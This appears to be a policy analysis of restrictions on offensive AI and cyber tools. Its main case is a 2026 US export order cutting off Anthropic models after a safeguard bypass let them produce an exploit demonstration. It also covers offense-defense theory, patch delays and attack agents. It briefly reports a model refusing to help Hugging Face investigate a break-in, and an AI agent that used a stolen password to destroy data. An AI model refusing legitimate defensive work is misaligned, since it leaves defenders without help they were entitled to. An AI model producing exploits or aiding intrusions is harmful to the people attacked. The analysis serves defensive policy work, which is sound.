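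The second reply is that the models' answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers a model's output if it helps someone build attack software. This is the better argument, because the user does receive the answer. But it would justify requiring a licence only for certain answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the whole of both models, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets. To justify that, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers.

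A letter limited to the model weights would have been easier to justify, because a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights probably does receive the technology. But it would not have changed any customer's access, and it would have shut out some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

No court has settled whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case once access returned.

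### Sorting users by passport

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The fear was reasonable, since Anthropic had attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Nearly all officers of a foreign intelligence service are foreign nationals, so a perfect nationality check would catch most of them. An officer could evade a ban on particular countries by using an account in a third country, so a worldwide rule is also harder to evade.

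The rule shut out foreign nationals, hardly any of whom are intelligence officers. It blocked British bank security teams and Indian students in California but did not restrict American criminals. It was also least effective against the intelligence officers it targeted, because intelligence services are unusually good at creating false identities.

Suppose 80% of attackers and 50% of defenders are foreign. A perfect check would have a selectivity of 80/50, or 1.6. If half of the foreign attackers got past it using a stolen American account or a front company, the check would stop only 40% of attackers, and its selectivity would fall to 0.8.

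Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Even a passport scan at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that requests also come from companies' internal tools and autonomous agents. When an agent calls the model from a shared company account, the model's developer may not know which employee started it, let alone that employee's nationality.

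So a rule that was selective as written became a general shutdown. A shutdown stops attackers and defenders alike, which gives it a selectivity of about 1. By the criterion used earlier, it is worthwhile only if attackers would have done more harm with the models than defenders would have done good.

The result was probably worse for Mythos 5. Only vetted partners had access, so an attacker would have needed to steal a partner's account or work inside a partner organisation. No one has shown that the shutdown cut off any attackers, though it cut off all of the model's legitimate users.

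Whether the order was defensible for Fable 5 depends on how serious the bypass was. Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". If he was right, it was defensible to switch the model off for a few days while engineers repaired it, despite the order's clumsy legal wording. The published evidence suggests the bypass was less serious than that. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. An intelligence officer who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have quickly got the same result from another model.

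Outsiders agreed with Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's findings, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government has not published its technical assessment. Four members of Congress asked for it on 18 June in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), and also asked whether officials had held other companies' models to the same standard.

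The silence was more damaging because Anthropic had already clashed with the administration. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some observers suspected that the order was another punishment. No public evidence proves this, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the order was issued in a secret letter to one company.

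### What changed before 30 June

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When a request to Fable 5 triggers the filter, the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which inconveniences honest programmers. It probably hinders attackers very little, because weaker models could already do what the technique had unlocked.

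Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant bypasses, share its reports on attackers before publication and set aside computing power for government tests. In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters, 30 June).

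Foreigners regained access to Fable 5 on the same terms as Americans, and none of the announced changes was a nationality check. The remedy was therefore unrelated to the rule the department had used to select users. According to Anthropic, government testers had also judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the promises may have mattered more to the decision than the filter did.

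A more useful result may be a draft scale for judging bypasses, which Anthropic is writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first of these. If officials had had such a scale in June, they would at least have had to explain why they were acting on a low score. However, companies that sell models shouldn't be the only ones to write the scale.

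### Selection by approved list

On 26 June Lutnick replaced the nationality test for access to Mythos 5 with a list of named organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that organisations listed in an annex to his letter no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's own. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) says the listed organisations included major companies and government agencies.

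A list of approved organisations is far easier to apply, because Anthropic knows which customer's account a request comes from and the customer can supervise its staff. By admitting those organisations' foreign employees, the department conceded that nationality is a poor guide to intent once someone trustworthy vouches for the person. The list also explains why the more dangerous model returned first, since its users were few and known, whereas nobody could list Fable 5's users.

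The same day, OpenAI also announced a restricted list. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that, at the government's request, the company was limiting its new model to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. There were roughly 20 partners, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved them one by one. The government had not imposed a licence requirement, but refusing its request would have been risky after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Sol was available to ordinary users by August.

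Short access lists keep out nearly all attackers, but also nearly all defenders. If 20 organisations get a model, the list's selectivity by headcount is close to 1, much like the shutdown's. Selectivity is higher only if the listed organisations do a large share of the defensive work. If those 20 could provide 60% of the total benefit, for instance by fixing software that everyone uses, the other 40% would be lost and the list's selectivity would be about 2.5.

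That makes the choice of names decisive, and the public knows almost nothing about how officials made it. Lutnick could change the annex at any time, and he published no criteria for inclusion. Representative Lori Trahan complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out." Glasswing also had foreign members, but the organisations that regained Mythos 5 in June were American. Anthropic was still discussing the foreign partners with the government on 30 June, when the law no longer required a licence for any of them. A foreign power company in Glasswing had passed Anthropic's vetting, lost the model because of a flaw in a different product, and then had to wait while American firms got it back.

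### A rule on chips

The Commerce Department has since issued a general export rule on AI, but it covers hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or certain other countries. Because the rule restricts remote users by licensing the chips, the department did not have to claim that remote use is itself an export.

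The same rule formally deleted the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The export list now has no entry specific to AI models, and developers have no published threshold for when a new model might need a licence. The department can still require one by sending another letter.

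## Where restriction favoured defenders and where it did not

The June export order cut off every customer of two models to stop a small number of foreign intelligence officers, but licensed testers barely noticed when Microsoft and Fortra shut down cracked Cobalt Strike servers. Most of the other cases fall between these extremes. Nobody has measured selectivity in any of them, so the last two columns of the table are judgements based on the evidence in each case.

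| Case | What the restriction covered | Sign that separated users | Who could refuse | Substitution by attackers | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | Methods and data | Need to know, though no system existed to check it | Journal editors | Hard, except for experts | Months of delay; far more if the details had stayed secret |
| Synthetic DNA | Dangerous sequences | The sequence, then evidence about the customer | Suppliers | Possible through unscreened suppliers and old benchtop machines | Low for most, higher for pathogen researchers |
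| Wassenaar controls | Exports of tools for intrusion software | Technical function, then destination, user and purpose | Governments | Easy, since public tools are exempt | High under the 2015 US proposal, apparently low under the current rule |
| Cobalt Strike | Licences, later cracked servers | Buyer's identity and need, later a watermark | Fortra, later courts and hosting companies | Easy, through cracked copies or Sliver | Many refused applicants; almost nothing from takedowns |
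| HexStrike AI and Villager | Nothing, since the developers released them to everyone | None | Nobody after release | Unnecessary | None |
| MCP | Access to a server, if its operator requires a login | An account, which says nothing about purpose | Operators of servers and AI applications | Very easy, by running the tool directly | Low now; paperwork and lost privacy if IDs became compulsory |
| MCP Registry and ClawHub | Listings | The publisher's account and the tool's content and wording | Registry staff | Easy, through other catalogues | Near zero for malware, possibly high for security tools |
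| Vetted security models | The strongest models and permission to use them for attacks | Verified identity, stated work and monitored behaviour | Anthropic and OpenAI | Hard until open-weight models catch up | High for defenders who wait or never get in |
| June 2026 export order | Two Anthropic models | Nationality, then a list of approved organisations | US Commerce Department | Easy for the disputed ability | Every customer lost access, some for nearly three weeks |

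Four restrictions probably favoured defenders: DNA screening, the takedowns of Cobalt Strike servers, ClawHub's removal of malware, and the first months of vetted access to models. In each case, someone still controlled something attackers needed, such as a parcel or a server, and could judge them on more than what they said about themselves. The 2015 American version of the Wassenaar controls would probably have favoured attackers. The export order hurt defenders, and there is no public sign that it stopped an attack. There is too little evidence to say which side benefited in the cases of the bird flu papers, Fortra's vetting of buyers and the current export rules.

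### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing dangerous research helps attackers more than defenders. Their answer depends on five things:

1. whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from one another;
2. whether they could use it without further money, equipment or skill;
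3. whether defenders would have known of the danger without the publication;
4. whether a good defence exists, and how many more people would work on one after publication;
5. what it costs to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

A paper is little help to attackers who could make the discovery themselves or who can't understand it. It most helps those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Redacting the bird flu papers would have hindered mainly this group. Working code extends the zone to people with less skill, so a free harness helps more attackers than a paper describing one.

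Most considerations favour publishing a software flaw, at least once the developer has had time to prepare a patch. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, and the developer can often write a patch within weeks that removes it completely and reaches users through automatic updates. By contrast, a new virus may have no vaccine. Locks are also hard to patch. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building. The case for publication is weaker still for uranium enrichment, because a centrifuge design helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone protect against one.

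An attack agent fits neither pattern well. Publishing one doesn't tell developers what to patch, but unlike a centrifuge, it can help defenders find weaknesses in their own networks and fix them. Whether publication helps defenders depends on how many of them run the agent and how quickly they make the repairs.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a popular defence of publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing anyway. If every researcher reasons this way, everyone publishes, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what policy the whole field should follow. This is good advice for a profession that can agree on norms, but it is less useful to a company acting alone. ThreatBook, for example, could close CyberStrikeAI but had no say over Cairn.

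### When both sides search harder

AI also lets attackers and defenders do much more of what they already did. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that this can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because invaders can go round it, but extending it along the whole border may stop them.

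Their model of software flaws works the same way. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *X* and defenders find *Y*. The two sides' discoveries are independent, nobody adds new flaws, and defenders fix whatever they find. Any given flaw escapes the defenders with probability 1 − *Y*/*N*, so attackers can expect to end up with

*X* × (1 − *Y*/*N*)

flaws that only they know about. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers get 9 usable ones. If each side finds 50, they get 25. But if each finds 90, attackers are back to 9, and at 100 they have none.

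This means that a restriction with a selectivity of 1, which hinders both sides equally, can help or hurt defenders depending on how far the search has gone. Suppose a restriction halves the number of flaws each side finds. If each side would have found 40, attackers' usable flaws fall from 24 to 16. If each would have found 80, attackers' usable flaws rise from 16 to 24, because the restriction stops defenders who were close to finding all the flaws.

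Garfinkel and Dafoe identify conditions that are sufficient for the turn towards defence. Attackers must need a gap to succeed, and a flaw must be useless to them once it is repaired. Defenders must be able to cover every weakness with enough effort, and attackers must be likely to find a gap if defenders make less effort than that. Missile defence probably fails the coverage condition because a ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, so adding missiles on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

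For software too, coverage is the condition in doubt. Developers keep adding code, and the November results on the Linux kernel suggest that a stronger AI model can find flaws that a weaker one would miss. But the theoretical model treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated, and Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would favour defenders. That is a good reason to give defenders an AI model before attackers have a similar one, because defenders can then remove the flaws that attackers are about to find.

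The model leaves out attacks that don't need a software flaw. JadePuffer's agent logged in to a database with a stolen password, which searching code for flaws would not have prevented.

### Organisations that don't install the patch

The argument from patching assumes that organizations install the patches. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think the argument fails for "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software and spend little on security. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor login.

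This happened even at Equifax, a large credit agency. In March 2017 the company learned of a serious flaw in the web software Apache Struts and began patching at once, but its staff missed an old application. Attackers entered in May and stayed for 76 days, taking records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had found eight serious weaknesses in how Equifax managed patches and had recommended automating the work.

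Many such organisations escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by making each further attack cheaper. AI also shortens the time available for patching, since attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. One of them had used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from their public descriptions and the code's change history.

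More recent figures suggest that patching has not kept up:

- Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The data come from before the surge in AI-assisted searching.
- Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* draws on the same Verizon study and notes that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than the year before.
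- The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws known to be under attack, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Moody's and Verizon may have measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that patching slowed by half.
- Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, where 86% to 97% of open serious flaws had been open for more than 90 days. This exaggerates the usual delay, because flaws that firms fix quickly drop out of a count of open ones.

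Slow patching changes the result of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If organisations install fixes for only 26% of the flaws that defenders find, then out of 100 flaws, attackers can use about 10 when each side finds 10, 44 when each finds 50, and 74 when each finds them all. The number would eventually start to fall as both sides found more only if organisations fixed more than half of what defenders find. For an organisation below that level, slowing both sides' searches would reduce the danger however many flaws they were finding, though the same restriction could harm a company that patches at once.

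Organisations with enough money can patch faster, but rushing may cause new problems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, which a school or small hospital can't do. Outages in November at organisations including Microsoft and the US aviation regulator suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems.

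So far, attackers have exploited few of the vulnerabilities that AI has discovered. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who thought AI was still helping people find flaws more than exploit them. This is evidence against the gloomiest forecasts, but it dates from July, and even a small share of a very large number of vulnerabilities can lead to many attacks. A single Windows flaw let the WannaCry ransomware cause more than $4 billion in losses in 2017, two months after Microsoft had released the patch.

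### Attack agents for defenders

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need attack agents of their own. Like Murphy and Stone, they reason that an agent can try thousands of targets so cheaply that an attacker profits even if most attempts fail. Refusals and filters don't stop someone who runs an open-weight model, so such attacks will come whatever the large developers do. A list of flaws doesn't show defenders which ones an attacker could combine into a working attack, so they have to attack their own systems first to find out.

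Zhuo and colleagues want tight control over attack agents, although their argument sounds like one for open release. They would test each version of an agent and release it in stages according to its ability. The agent would work only inside audited copies of real systems, cut off from the internet, with a log of every action. Developers would then use the results to train agents that only detect and repair flaws, and release those to everyone.

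The weak point is turning attack into defence. A repair reveals the flaw it fixes, as Murphy and Stone found, so publishing thousands of repairs also gives attackers thousands of leads. An isolated copy can't reproduce everything in a real network, such as the forgotten server at Equifax. A penetration tester at a small firm would still need an agent that can run on the firm's own systems. Zhuo and colleagues make a convincing case that defenders need someone to attack their systems with these agents, but not that every defender needs their own agent.

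### The case for neutral infrastructure

One argument for treating all users of shared infrastructure alike is that its operators can't see a user's purpose. A port scan or a password audit looks the same whoever orders it, so any rule against attackers must use a substitute for purpose, such as an approved description, a nationality or a verified account, and determined attackers can fake or steal all of these. The end-to-end argument supports the same conclusion, because a protocol can't check an agreement that exists only between a tester and a client.

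The problem gets worse as copies of a tool spread, which happened with Cobalt Strike, because honest people make up a growing share of those still shut out.

Gatekeepers also make mistakes, and the people they wrongly refuse may have no alternative. According to Happe and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus was the model that refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in. They also worry about how few gatekeepers there are. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, American companies had over 52% of the market in May 2026 and Chinese companies more than 35%, although these figures leave out customers who go directly to a developer. A hospital in Africa or South America has little influence over any of these companies, and neutral rules would mean it didn't have to depend on their judgement.

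### The case for restriction

Some operators, such as the developers of hosted models, see far more than a single request. The example of DNA suppliers shows that evidence about customers can distinguish between those whose orders look identical.

Copying is also less of a problem for the strongest models, because attackers can't simply download them. A restriction that stops people who could use a capable agent but couldn't build one may prevent a good deal of harm, even while state hackers get round it.

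Most people use what they find first, so the tools a registry promotes affect many users even if it bans nothing. Safe default settings do little to stop someone who means harm, as the Thai intrusion showed, but they prevent accidents and barely inconvenience honest users.

Mistakes by gatekeepers are a reason to publish criteria, allow appeals and provide emergency access. They justify complete neutrality only if they do more damage than attackers would have done without the restrictions. Even a neutral rule can favour attackers or defenders in practice.

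Happe and colleagues combine the two positions. They generally favour open-weight models, because defenders can inspect and run them, but they would keep models with offensive abilities on their developers' servers and check every customer's identity. Someone can accept all the arguments for neutrality for a port scanner and still reject them for GPT-6 Cyber.

### The facts in dispute

A temporary restriction works if defenders can find flaws, patch them and install the updates before attackers get an equal substitute, and much of the disagreement is about how long each side needs. If open-weight models take six months to catch up and the median time to install a patch is 87 days, half of the repairs would be in place about halfway through that period, but only if the developer had the patch ready on the first day. If the gap is three months, as "a few months" might mean, about half would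 still be missing when attackers caught up. Supporters of neutrality tend to expect a short gap and slow repairs.

They also tend to think that skilled attackers do most of the damage. If that is right, stopping beginners achieves little. JadePuffer's apparently amateur operator destroyed a company's data, while a state-sponsored group carried out the 2025 espionage campaign. Two cases are too few to show how much of the harm comes from amateurs and how much from skilled attackers. Insurers and police forces might be able to estimate this from their records of past attacks.

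It should be easier to find out what happens to honest users after a refusal. Suppliers know how many applicants they reject and how long the others wait. They could follow up with a sample of rejected applicants to see who found another tool, who gave up, and who turned out to be dishonest. Without these figures, a supplier can call its vetting a success just because it turned people away.

Nobody knows whether the supply of serious flaws will run out. If it doesn't, a single head start won't be enough, and defenders will need early access to each new model.

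### Help that excludes nobody

Some measures, such as repairing servers, favour defenders without anyone having to decide who the attackers are. They also keep working if an attacker switches from Cairn to another harness, because the server is repaired whichever harness the attacker uses.

One way to favour defenders is to give findings first to the people who can fix the problem, as researchers do when they report a flaw privately. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can also prepare defensive tools and advice, and release them before the riskier material.

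The head start has to reach the organisation that runs the software as well as its developer. After researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, in 2014, users of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for their suppliers to pass on a simple fix, and some suppliers had already gone out of business. Software that runs on its supplier's servers avoids this delay, because the supplier can update every customer at once. Moving a small organisation to such a service may protect it more than giving it an AI scanner.

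Subsidised testing would help organisations that have nobody to test their systems. Murphy and Stone recommend that governments provide or partly pay for security audits of small firms. An auditor can use a powerful agent on the firm's behalf, so the firm itself needs no access to it. But Equifax was audited and failed to act on the findings. Murphy and Stone would therefore also let people sue a company that loses their data after neglecting reasonable precautions, with minimum standards set by law. This would give large companies a reason to fix the problems an audit finds, though a small firm may not know it could be sued.

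Maintainers of free software need help as well. cURL stopped paying for bug reports, and the Center for Internet Security notes that a backlog of findings also closed the Internet Bug Bounty, a reward programme on the platform HackerOne. Happe and colleagues want governments to fund maintainers directly. They also praise the Linux developers for deleting code that nobody maintains, since attackers can't exploit code that is no longer there.

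Organisations can prepare for attacks on flaws they have not yet patched. In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec advises them to assume that attackers will exploit some flaw before it is patched. For example, a hospital that keeps its patient records separate from its public website may lose the website without losing the records.
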